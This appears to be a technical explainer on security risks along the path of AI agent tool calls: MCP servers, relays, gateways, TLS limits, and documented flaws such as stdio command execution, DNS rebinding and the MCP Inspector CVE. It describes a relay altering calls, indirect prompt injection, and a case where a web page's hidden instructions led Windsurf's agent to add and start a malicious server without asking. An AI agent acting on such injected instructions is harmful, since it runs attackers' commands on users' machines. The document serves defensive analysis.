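# Supply-chain risk in AI agent tool calls: MCP servers, relays and trust in the transport layer

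## How a tool call travels and what is assumed about its path

An AI agent pairs a language model with software that can take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a command or cancelling a booking. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured message that names an action and its arguments, and other software carries out the action. There may be half a dozen components between the model and the program that acts, and different companies or volunteers often run them. Supply-chain risk here is the chance that one of these components causes an action the user did not want, whether through malice, a break-in or error.

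Most agent software executes any well-formed call that arrives over the connection it expects. This looks safe because each connection is usually encrypted. Judging whether it is safe requires knowing the path a call takes, what encryption establishes about a single connection, and what it does not establish.

### The tool-call loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between an application and a model. The developer lists the tools on offer, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. The agent framework, the software that sits between the model and the tools, then runs a loop:

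1. The framework sends the user's message and the tool definitions to the model provider.
2. The response comes back with a flag showing that the model stopped in order to use a tool, and with one or more tool calls. Each call holds an identifier, the tool's name and an object of arguments.
3. The framework runs the named operation with those arguments.
4. The framework sends a new request that contains the conversation so far, the model's last response and the tool's result. The identifier ties the result to its call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains.
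5. The framework repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model returns a final answer or stops for some other reason.

In step 3, the framework executes the call based only on the message it received. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as r = (x, c), where x is the text a person reads and c is the part that software executes. The framework computes exec(c) without first testing whether auth_S(c) = 1, meaning that the model S produced c. According to the paper, the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue all run calls without this check.

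A less obvious consequence of step 4 is that a tool's result goes back to the provider with every later request in the same task, because each new request repeats the earlier conversation. Anyone who can read that traffic therefore gets the user's data several times.

Calls to web search and a few other tools skip most of this path because Anthropic runs the code on its own machines and sends the application a record of what ran. These calls cross no network outside Anthropic's control before they execute. However, Anthropic says that tools executed by the developer's own code make up the vast majority of the traffic. Those calls take the long path.

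### The Model Context Protocol

*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) recounts that connecting a model to an outside tool used to require separate code for each vendor, with its own authentication and schema handling. Anthropic proposed a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The following year, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported more than three million weekly downloads of the MCP package. The release post for the protocol's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The two figures do not count the same packages, and downloads are not users, but the growth is clear.

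MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool. It runs one or more clients, and each client talks to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, data sources and prompt templates. It may be a large hosted service or a small script on the user's own laptop. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host handles consent and security policy, and a server should neither read the whole conversation nor look into other servers.

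The specification assigns these duties to programs, but the protocol cannot itself enforce them. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of MCP tools, notes that on the server side, input checks, authentication, limits on what a tool may do and boundaries between tools mostly depend on whoever wrote each server.

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC. JSON is a text format of names and values, and RPC stands for remote procedure call, a way for one program to have another run a function. A client first sends a `tools/list` request and receives the server's tool definitions. To use a tool it sends a `tools/call` request. Leaving out some metadata, a search of a mailbox looks like this:

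```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_mail",
            "arguments": {"query": "invoice from the venue"}}}
```

The message travels over one of two standard transports. With stdio, the host starts the server as a process on the same machine, and the two exchange unencrypted text through the process's standard input and output, without using a network. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, often on the internet, and the client sends each message as a separate HTTP POST request, the kind a browser makes when it submits a form. The specification has authentication rules for this transport, but the general one in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* is worded as a "should".

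Since the July 2026 revision of the MCP specification, a client must copy the method and the tool's name from the message body into HTTP headers, so that a gateway (a go-between that routes, filters or logs MCP traffic) can handle the request without parsing the body. Because a gateway may rely on the headers while the server acts on the body, any server that processes the body must reject a request in which the two differ.

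### Hashes, signatures, tokens and supply chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and for modern functions nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash. Someone who already has the correct hash can therefore check whether a downloaded file has been altered. A hash that arrives with the data does not protect against an attacker, because anyone who can alter the data can compute a matching hash.

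The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret that both sides share, so the checker could have produced the code too. Both checks depend on already having the right key, and a valid signature is not evidence that the data is true or harmless.

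An access token is a credential that a client sends with a request to show what it is allowed to do. It is often a long string issued through OAuth, an authorization standard. The usual type is the bearer token, which anyone who copies it can use until it expires.

A software supply chain is everything a program depends on that its user did not write: libraries, the registries that distribute them, the tools that build them, and the services the program calls while it runs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) counts the relays between agents and model providers as part of this chain. Such services are harder to vet than packages. A developer can pin a package by accepting only the version with a particular hash, but a hosted relay or remote MCP server gives the user no file to hash, and its operator can replace the code between requests.

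### What TLS guarantees

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind HTTPS. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current standard and lists three properties that the channel should have even when an attacker controls the entire network between the two ends:

- Authentication: the client can verify the server's identity. Verification of the client by the server is optional.
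- Confidentiality: only the two endpoints can read the data, although an observer can still learn roughly how much of it there is.
- Integrity: an attacker cannot modify the data without detection.

A handshake establishes these properties. The client and server each send one half of a key exchange, which lets both of them, but not an eavesdropper, compute the same secret keys. The server then sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority ties a public key to a domain name, and the server signs the handshake with the matching private key. The two sides then encrypt everything they send in separately protected records. If a record is altered, the recipient's software detects the change and ends the connection.

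After the handshake, the client has good evidence that it is talking to whoever controls a certain domain name. The standard leaves the interpretation of certificates to application designers, so this evidence depends on the software checking the certificate properly and on a user or administrator having entered the right name.

TLS does not guarantee that the endpoint is honest. If a developer configures an agent to use a relay at a given address, TLS correctly authenticates that relay and protects the traffic until the relay decrypts it. The handshake does not verify what code the relay runs, whether anyone has broken into the machine, or what the operator plans to do with the data. Luo and colleagues contrast the relay with the classic man-in-the-middle attacker, who must forge a certificate, break a cipher or hijack a route. The relay needs none of these methods because the user's own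 settings give it the plaintext.

TLS protects integrity and authenticity "only over a single TLS connection", but the path between client and application may consist of several. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) gives this as a reason for signing messages separately. Its standard example is a gateway that terminates TLS, meaning that it ends one encrypted connection, handles the plaintext, and opens another. Even if both connections are secure, TLS does not protect the message inside the gateway.

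TLS also gives the same protection to a request to delete a mailbox, a request to count its messages, and a tool description that contains malicious instructions.

These limits hardly matter for establishing a call's origin when the framework connects directly to the provider. Luo and colleagues observe that, with no party in between, the call the framework runs is necessarily the one the provider sent. Developers who added no further check were relying on this, and it was true of the networks they had. Relays then put a party in between, but the software kept treating received calls as before.

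### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark described the general principle in 1984 in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which considers where functions such as reliability or encryption belong in a layered system. They argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends, so a communication system cannot provide them by itself.

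"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses the main example of moving a file from computer A to computer B. The network might corrupt the data, as might A's disk, the memory of either machine, or a bug in the software that copies data between buffers. Even a perfect network would prevent only the first of these errors, so the program still needs its own check. It stores the file with a checksum, a short value computed from the contents, like a hash but meant for detecting accidental errors. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the values differ, the program tries again. This check catches errors from any of these sources.

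Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at MIT that closely resembles the relay problem. Gateways connected several local networks there, and a checksum protected each hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that the checksums made transmission reliable, but the data was unprotected while inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly. Some were corrupted even though the checksums passed on every hop, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

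The paper applies the same reasoning to encryption. If the network does the encrypting, users must trust it with the keys, the data is unencrypted once it reaches the target machine, and the application must still check that the message is authentic. Channel security is therefore different from end-to-end integrity. Channel security prevents anyone outside a connection from reading or altering what crosses it, while end-to-end integrity lets the final receiver verify that a message is what its original author produced, regardless of who handled it on the way.

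Channel security is still useful. Saltzer and colleagues allow lower layers a role in performance, and the case for giving them a role in security is stronger, because TLS reduces the parties who could alter a message from anyone on the network to a short list of named endpoints. The remaining risk is that one of those endpoints alters the message.

The argument needs two adjustments before it fits tool calls. First, the check must withstand a hostile relay, whereas the MIT gateway was only faulty. A plain checksum catches random byte swaps, but a hostile relay can change a call and recompute the checksum, so the check needs a key that the relay does not have. Second, a tool call, unlike a file, need not arrive identical bit for bit. HTTP intermediaries may, and sometimes must, alter the messages they forward, as Backman and colleagues point out, and a relay needs to read part of each message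 to route it. An end-to-end check therefore has to tolerate harmless rewriting and still fail when the action changes, which is the main difficulty for the signature schemes that researchers have proposed.

### One call and its connections

Suppose a user types, "Search my mail for the venue's invoice, then post a summary to the events channel." The agent framework, which is also the MCP host, runs on the user's laptop and reaches the model through a relay. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, developers use relays to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep working when one provider fails. The user's employer routes MCP traffic through a gateway to two servers, one for mail and one for the chat service.

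The first tool call, the mail search, makes the following journey. Every stop in the table holds the call in plaintext.

| Stop | What happens to the call there | Connection onward |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model generates the call and the provider's software packs it into a response | TLS connection 1 |
| Relay | Decrypts the response, may convert it to another provider's format, encrypts it again | TLS connection 2 |
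| Agent framework with MCP client | Parses the call, looks up the tool, may ask the user for approval, rewrites the call as a JSON-RPC request | TLS connection 3 |
| Gateway | Decrypts the request, applies a policy, logs it, encrypts it again | TLS connection 4 |
| MCP server for mail | Decodes the arguments, builds a query in the mail service's own format, attaches an access token | TLS connection 5 |
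| Mail service | Runs the search | None |

That makes five encrypted connections and six places where the call exists in plaintext, four of them between its origin and its execution. A chain of n connections has n − 1 such intermediate points. Without the relay and the gateway, the chain would have three connections and two intermediate points, the framework and the MCP server. A local server on stdio would remove one encrypted connection, but the call would still be in plaintext at both ends. A hosted service that decrypts traffic where it enters its network would add another plaintext point that the user cannot see.

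Whether TLS authenticates the sender or the receiver of a call by default also depends on which of them opened the connection. On connections 1 and 2, the call travels as a response. The framework opened connection 2 to the relay and the relay opened connection 1 to the provider, so the framework has authenticated the relay but has no cryptographic evidence about the provider. On connections 3 to 5, the call travels as a request, from the party that opened the connection to the party that accepted it. TLS's mandatory server authentication therefore verifies the receiver's identity for the sender. The receiver, which is about to act on the call, cannot verify the sender through TLS unless the operators have enabled client authentication, and usually relies on an access token instead.

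The search result returns by the same route to the framework, which sends it through the relay to the model. The model then makes a second tool call to post the summary. This call goes from the gateway to the chat server and then to the chat service, using two more connections. In total, the task uses seven connections. It takes three exchanges with the model, each with two hops out and two back, and two tool calls, each with three hops out and three back. Carrying out the one-sentence instruction therefore takes 24 crossings of encrypted connections, not counting the initial requests for tool definitions.

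The relay has access to more data than any other stop on the path. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal for securing such relays with special hardware, lists what passes through one in readable form: prompts, tool definitions and outputs, any credentials in the traffic, and the tool calls themselves. In the example, the text of the user's mail passes through the relay twice, once when the framework reports the search result and again when it reports that the summary has been sent. MCP has a rule that a server should not read the whole conversation, but there is no equivalent rule on the relay's side of the framework.

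It is unclear how common the longer path is. Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and found 25 interactive agents or front ends for which a custom model endpoint made sense. Of those, 23 accepted the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint. The survey measures how many applications permit a relay, not how many users in general have one, and its sample came only from applications that already use one.

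### The five premises

When the mail service runs the search, the user takes it for granted that this is the search the request called for. For the journey to support that conclusion, five things have to be true:

1. Each connection is secure and reaches the intended party.
2. Everyone who decrypts a message forwards it unchanged, apart from rewriting that leaves its meaning alone.
3. Every component reads the same bytes as the same call.
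4. The server and its tools are still the ones that the user or an administrator approved.
5. The call carries only the authority that the user meant it to have.

TLS supports only the first premise, and only when software uses it and checks certificates correctly. All five premises are necessary, because a wrong action can follow if any one of them is false, even when the other four are true.

Premise 1 fails if the connection between the gateway and the mail server is unencrypted, because someone on that network can replace the search terms in transit or send the server a search of their own. This can happen even when every appointed component behaves perfectly.

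Even if every connection is secure, the relay can change one value in the second call so that the summary goes to a public channel instead of the events channel. The framework receives a valid call over an authenticated connection and executes it. Luo and colleagues report that researchers probed 428 relays sold in public markets and found nine that injected code into responses, so premise 2 does fail in practice. The same vulnerability exists with a relay that has never altered anything, because the framework could not tell if the relay started to.

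Premise 3 can fail even if nothing alters the call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, count up to half a dozen components that parse the same arguments: provider, gateways, software kits, framework, the guard that approves a call and the executor that runs it. The JSON standard recommends, but does not require, unique names within an object. If an object has two "channel" fields with different values, one parser may keep the first and another the last, so that the gateway approves a post to one channel and the server posts to another. A tampering intermediary is the easiest source of such a message, but not the only one. The ten models tested in the paper never wrote a repeated name into the call itself, but they copied repeated names unchanged from outside content into JSON text inside an argument, where a guard and an executor could interpret them differently.

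Premise 4 is that the program receiving the call has not changed since the user approved it. If it has, a call can arrive intact and mean the same thing to everyone, yet still do something new. For example, a user might approve a mail server whose search tool searches mail. If the server's operator, or someone who has taken over the operator's account, releases a version that also copies each result to an outside address, the request on the wire looks the same as before. MCP lets a server notify subscribed clients that its list of tools has changed, but a server can replace the code behind a tool without changing the definition that clients see.

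Premise 5 matters here because excess permission can change the effect of a call without altering its text. What "Search my mail" does depends on whose token the server attaches. With the employee's own read-only token, the server searches one mailbox, but with an administrator's token for the whole company, it may run the same query over everyone's mail, and the summary then goes to the events channel. The protocol offers limited help because, as *Agent Smith in Action* notes, MCP leaves boundaries between tools to individual servers. Isolating servers from one another does not prevent the leak either, because the host itself carries text from the mail server into the arguments of a call to the chat server. The user asked for that transfer in this case but might not in the next.

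The five premises are necessary but not sufficient, because they concern the path and not the model. A message in the inbox may contain instructions that lead the model to post something else, an attack known as indirect prompt injection, or the model may misunderstand the request. Secure connections, honest relays, matching parsers and unchanged tools would still deliver the mistaken call exactly as the model issued it. Only premise 5 limits the damage, since a call with narrow authority can do less harm regardless of who or what produced it.

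## Local connections between an agent and its tools

Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent that uses them. Their messages never cross a network, so someone listening on the Wi-Fi cannot read them. But the first premise, that each connection is secure and reaches the intended party, can still fail. A local connection can lead to the wrong program, and a remote attacker can sometimes open one.

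### Why software trusts stdio

Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that a stdio server runs as a child process of its client. The operating system normally gives only these two processes access to the channel between them, and the channel has no port that a web page or another computer could connect to. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends stdio as a way to limit access to only the client.

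Local connections over stdio have no login step. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) says stdio implementations should not follow the OAuth procedure for HTTP and should instead take credentials from the environment, the named values a process receives when it starts. A local mail server might find its access token there because the user once pasted it into a configuration file. The server usually runs under the user's own account, so it can read the user's files and start other programs.

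All of this is reasonable if the host started the right program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the software development kits (SDKs), the official libraries for building clients and servers, do not defend either side of a stdio channel against the other. Once a malicious server is running, it can execute any code, and a malicious client fully controls the process it started. The security of stdio therefore depends on who chose the program. Even a program that the user chose may come from a malicious package, but in the cases below someone else chose it.

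### How a configuration value becomes a command

A host learns which server to start from a configuration entry with a command and its arguments, such as `python` and `myapp.py`. In April 2026 the application security company OX Security disclosed what it considers a design flaw in how the official SDKs handle this entry. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, anyone who can influence the two fields can run any operating-system command on the host's machine. The steps are short:

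1. An application accepts an MCP configuration entry, for example from a settings page.
2. It passes the command and arguments to the SDK. The adapter code that Cantina reproduces checks only that both fields are present.
3. The SDK asks the operating system to start the named program, with the permissions of the application.
4. The client tries to talk to the new process in MCP.
5. If the process is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error. By then the command has already run.

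A client can find out whether a program answers in MCP only by running it, so it is hard to see how validation could come before execution. OX Security emphasizes that the program runs first, and critics of Anthropic have repeated the point. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes their own secure gateway, describes this as executing first and validating second. A malicious program could answer correctly and still do harm, so any useful check has to come before step 3 and concern where the command came from.

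### Who supplied the command

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 14 affected products, 12 of them with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. The 14 products differ considerably in who could fill in the two fields.

| Who could set the command | Products | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who could reach the application over the network | LangFlow (no CVE), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616) | An exposed interface for adding MCP servers |
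| Anyone with an account | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) | The same kind of interface behind a login; Bisheng let anyone register |
| Users limited to approved programs | Flowise (CVE-2026-40933), Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625) | Arguments that made an approved program run something else |
| Users offered only remote servers | Letta (no CVE), DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) | A request edited to ask for stdio |
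| The author of a web page | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615), GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720) | Instructions to the model, or a request from the victim's browser |

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, is meant for local use, but OX Security used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find 915 copies open to the internet. LangFlow gave a session token to any visitor who requested one, and the visitor needed only that token to add a stdio server.

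Letta's web interface offered only remote transports, but its source code still accepted stdio. The researchers created an ordinary entry, intercepted their own "test connection" request before it left their machine, and changed the transport type to stdio. Letta's production server then ran their command. OX's April summary lists the equivalent flaw in DocsGPT as a man-in-the-middle attack, which is misleading because the attacker alters their own request, and TLS delivers the altered version. Both companies have since patched their hosted services.

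Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, failed differently because the model itself could write to the configuration file. A web page showed the victim one text and gave Windsurf another, which contained instructions to add a server. Windsurf changed the file and started the new "server" without asking. The other coding tools that OX tested, including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, required at least one user action first. This requirement matters, although OX objects that a user can approve the edit without knowing what it does.

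MCP already had a rule for a related case, the one-click installation of local servers. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires the client to show the exact command in full, warn of the danger, and wait for explicit approval before installing. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands anyway. The proposal also does little to protect a hosted platform, where the person clicking "approve" may be the attacker.

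### How many systems the flaw reaches

OX's headline figures are more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The flyingpenguin post lists 73 million downloads for the MCP Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP software. The headline download figure presumably comes from their total, 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice, and a download is not evidence that an outsider can write to anyone's configuration. According to the same post, OX confirmed 7,374 public servers, and the 200,000 figure is an estimate.

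The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live production platforms. For a developer who writes their own configuration file on their own laptop, the flaw gives an attacker nothing new unless something else can edit that file, such as a model following a web page's instructions. After auditing an MCP server at his own company, Smimite similarly concluded in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the technical finding is narrower than a casual reader might assume from the headline.

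### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, a month after Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, as Tom's Hardware notes. Anthropic answered that running the command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, whose widely used libraries pass the same fields along, also declined to treat it as a vulnerability. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports their shared argument: whoever builds the client application must keep untrusted input away from the function that starts processes. (RCE stands for remote code execution.)

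Anthropic is right about the mechanism, because a function whose purpose is to start a program has to accept the name of a program. In most of the 14 products, the vulnerability is that the application let a stranger, a customer or a web page fill in a field that only the machine's operator should control. The severity is less clear for LiteLLM and LangBot, because it depends on whether their account holders were supposed to be able to run programs on the host.

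"Secure default" is harder to defend. An entry for a remote server contains an address to connect to, while a stdio entry contains a command to run, and both can go through the same settings form. A developer who means to let customers connect to a server can easily let them run programs too. Letta and DocsGPT made almost exactly this mistake. When this many teams misuse an interface in the same way, the interface is part of the problem, even if each team could have avoided the mistake.

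OX's remedies might not all have worked, however. One is for the SDKs to block high-risk programs, such as command shells, by default. Flowise had gone further and allowed only a few programs, but OX got past its filter in one step because one of them, the JavaScript package launcher `npx`, has an option that runs an arbitrary command. Even without that option, `npx` would fetch and run whatever package its caller names, so a list of approved program names barely limits what runs.

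OX also suggested that developers let users choose only from a list of complete commands fixed in advance. This would have fixed the vulnerabilities in the hosted platforms. It suits coding tools less well, since their users expect to add their own servers, and in Windsurf's case the list would need protection from the model. The easiest proposal to adopt is a flag that a developer must set before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. The flag would block nothing once set, but the developer and anyone reviewing the code could see from it what the function does. OX's claim that a single change to the protocol would instantly protect all downstream software seems too strong, but it is hard to see a good reason to refuse the flag.

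Anthropic instead changed its security notes to advise using stdio adapters with caution. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, so downstream developers can secure theirs. As of OX's April table, LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had released patches and Upsonic had added a warning.

### How a web page reaches a local server

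Some local servers use Streamable HTTP instead of stdio, for instance so that several clients can share one server. Such a server listens on a port at 127.0.0.1, an address a computer uses to reach itself, usually called "localhost". Other machines cannot connect to that address, so developers often conclude that the server needs no password.

The user's browser, however, runs on the same machine and executes code from every site the user visits. Browsers contain the danger with the same-origin policy, under which a page's script can freely read responses only from its own origin: the combination of protocol, host name and port from which the page came. The policy compares names, not the numerical addresses behind them. DNS rebinding exploits this, and Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the change of address at its centre. Against an MCP server, the attack goes as follows:

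1. The victim opens a page on a domain that the attacker controls. The attacker serves it over plain HTTP on the same port number that the local server uses. DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, returns the attacker's public address, and the browser loads the page with its script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the domain now points to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends another request to the same domain. Once the browser looks up the name again, it connects to the MCP server on the victim's own computer.
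4. The protocol, name and port are all unchanged, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. The script can ask for the list of tools, read the answer and call them.

The server receives the connection from the local machine, but that doesn't show which program opened it or whose instructions that program is following. Other programs on the computer can connect to the port too, including those of other users on a shared machine. TLS would stop DNS rebinding, since the local server has no valid certificate for the attacker's domain, but local servers rarely use it because no network seems to be involved.

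### The MCP Inspector case

MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, has a web interface and a local proxy that connects the interface to the server under test. The proxy listens on a local port and can start programs, because it launches stdio servers on request. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) showed that versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate these requests. A developer who followed the official quickstart guide would have had the proxy running in the background.

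A malicious page could therefore make the visitor's browser send the proxy one request that asked for stdio and contained a command. Lumelsky demonstrated this with DNS rebinding and, more simply, by sending the request to 0.0.0.0, an address that also reaches the local machine but that major browsers had failed to restrict. In the simpler attack, the same-origin policy could hide the response from the page, but the attacker did not need the response because the command ran when the request arrived.

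OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic first heard of it on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it again on 18 April. The public advisory followed on 13 June; GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. Version 0.14.1 checks where each request came from and requires a session token, a random secret that the proxy shares with its web interface.

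A token protects the proxy only while it stays secret. Model Context Protocol describes an attack with more steps on this kind of proxy. A malicious remote server sends the client a script disguised as a login address, and a client that doesn't check the address runs the script inside its own web interface. The script reads the proxy's token there and uses it to send an authenticated request that starts a command.

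### Checking the origin and binding to one address

Model Context Protocol's current rules for Streamable HTTP contain three protections. Servers must validate the Origin header, they should listen only on 127.0.0.1 when they run locally, and they should authenticate all connections. The three measures stop different attackers:

| Measure | Another machine on the network | A web page using DNS rebinding | Another program on the same machine |
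|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Checking the Origin and Host headers | Not stopped, since it can forge them | Stopped | Not stopped, for the same reason |
| Requiring a secret token | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped unless it can read the token |

Listening on 127.0.0.1 matters because the common alternative, 0.0.0.0, makes a server accept connections on every network interface. Anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could then try the port.

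The header check works because the browser writes the headers and a page's script cannot change them. After rebinding, the Origin header still contains the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only known origins can refuse the request. The specification requires a refusal only if the header is present and invalid, because desktop clients generally send no Origin header and a stricter rule would block them. Browsers also omit the header from some GET requests, so it helps to check the Host header as well, which contains the domain from the requested URL. The July 2026 revision reduced the problem by removing the GET endpoint, since browsers do attach an Origin header to POST requests.

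### Which SDKs protect by default

The Origin rule is not new. Model Context Protocol (2025) already had it as a "must" in the specification revision of 26 March 2025, the day on which Anthropic first heard about the Inspector flaw. The official SDKs took much longer to apply it by default. For at least four of the ten, security advisories describe local HTTP servers that a rebinding page could reach:

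- **Python:** the SDK had protection but left it off. Servers created with its `FastMCP()` function now have it on by default, according to Mondoo, a company that publishes a vulnerability database.
- **Go:** the SDK also left protection off. Mondoo reports that its two HTTP handlers now enable it by default, subject to a condition on how the server binds.
- **Rust:** the SDK did not validate the Host header, a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 (CVE-2026-42559). Since version 1.4.0, released on 9 April 2026, it accepts only local host names by default, as Mondoo records.
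- **Ruby:** versions before 0.23.0 inspected neither header, according to DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026), an advisory published on 30 July 2026.

The Ruby advisory appeared 16 months after the rule. None of these flaws affects servers that use stdio or local HTTP servers that properly authenticate their clients. The Python and Go advisories note that MCP's guidance already discouraged running a local HTTP server without authentication.

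The maintainers thus accepted that a library should protect against DNS rebinding even when the developer has not thought about the danger. Anthropic refused to apply the same principle to stdio commands. A technical reason for the difference is that a library can recognise a foreign host name without knowing anything about the application, but it cannot tell a command the user wanted from one an attacker supplied.

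Even header checks can break existing installations if they are enforced by default. Rapid7's entry for CVE-2026-11624 describes an MCP server whose developers added a list of allowed hosts in version 0.25.0 but set it to accept every host by default. The list of allowed origins has the same default. The server prints a warning when it starts, but an operator who overlooks it is as exposed as before.

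## Remote MCP servers: encryption and authentication

A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine, and its messages cross networks that neither the user nor the server's operator controls. Whether such a connection is secure and reaches the intended party comes down to three questions:

- Is the connection encrypted, so that nobody on the network can read or alter the messages?
- Is the program at the other end the server that the user meant to reach?
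- Is the caller allowed to use the server's tools?

Encryption, server authentication and client authentication are independent, though the word "secure" is often used for all three. A server with a valid certificate may run its tools for anyone on the internet. Another may require a secret key but accept it over an unencrypted connection. A client that encrypts everything but never checks certificates cannot tell who is decrypting its messages.

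### Where HTTPS is compulsory

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has three security rules for Streamable HTTP. None of them mentions encryption, and the one on authentication is a "should", which allows exceptions, rather than a "must", which is binding.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires HTTPS for every endpoint of the authorization server, which logs the user in and issues access tokens. Redirect URIs, the addresses the browser returns to after login, must also use HTTPS unless they are on the user's own machine. Neither requirement covers the MCP endpoint, which receives the tool calls.

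However, the same passage requires implementers to follow section 1.5 of OAuth 2.1, which goes further. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt et al., 2026) requires HTTPS for all "OAuth protocol URLs", meaning those of the authorization server, the resource server and the client. An MCP server that accepts access tokens is a resource server in OAuth's terms. A separate rule on bearer tokens requires confidentiality and integrity protection for traffic between the client and the resource server, so the HTTPS requirement applies to the MCP endpoint even if one argues that an endpoint for tool calls is not an OAuth protocol URL. Clients must also check the server's certificate. MCP cites draft 13 of OAuth 2.1, which is not yet a finished standard, but the HTTPS rule is the same in draft 14 (Hardt et al., 2025) and in the current draft 16.

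These rules apply only to servers that use MCP's authorization, which the protocol describes as optional. Even then, HTTP implementations "should" follow the rules but are not required to. A server that has no login, or that checks its own API key instead of using OAuth, can therefore run over plain HTTP without breaking them. The server with an API key is more worrying because the key can be stolen.

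The transport rules would close this gap by making HTTPS a "must" for every endpoint that is not on the user's own machine. Companies with internal servers might object, since certificates for private host names take more work, but a documented exception could address that without leaving encryption out of the list.

### What plain HTTP and unchecked certificates allow

Suppose an agent on a laptop in a hotel connects to a remote MCP server for mail over plain HTTP. Anyone who controls the hotel's network can read the search results and change them on the way back. They can also rewrite the tool definitions when the client first requests them, and the model will read the attacker's text as the description of the mail tools.

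The attacker can copy the user's credential too. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to send the access token with every request, so capturing one request is enough. An OAuth access token should expire soon afterwards, but an API key often works until somebody replaces it. Redirecting from HTTP to HTTPS does not protect the token if the client has already sent it in the first, unencrypted request.

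A developer may test an agent against a server with a self-signed certificate, which no certificate authority has signed. The client refuses to connect, and the quickest fix is to turn off the certificate check. If the check stays off in production, an attacker on the network can impersonate the server with any certificate. The attacker decrypts each message, reads or edits it, and forwards it to the real server over a second connection. Both connections are encrypted, and nothing appears wrong at either end. The developer could have kept the check on by adding the test certificate to the client's list of trusted certificates.

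Hardt et al. recommend an unbroken TLS connection from the client to the resource server. A gateway that filters MCP traffic interrupts that connection by design. This may be a reasonable tradeoff, but the gateway then handles the user's tokens in plaintext.

Two large measurement studies of remote MCP servers appeared in 2026. Their percentages describe who can call a server and don't show whether anyone can eavesdrop on its traffic, because neither study set out to test encryption. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that TLS is intact, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) excludes attackers who intercept other people's traffic.

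A similar scan could count plain-HTTP servers by attempting a TLS handshake at each address and comparing the certificate with the host name. Scanning servers cannot identify clients that skip certificate checks. To find those clients, researchers would have to read the source code of agent frameworks or test which frameworks connect to a server with a bad certificate.

### How a client obtains a token

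TLS lets the client check the server, while the server usually relies on an access token to check the caller. When a user adds a protected server, the client goes through these steps, according to Model Context Protocol:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document.
2. The client reads this document, which names one or more authorization servers.
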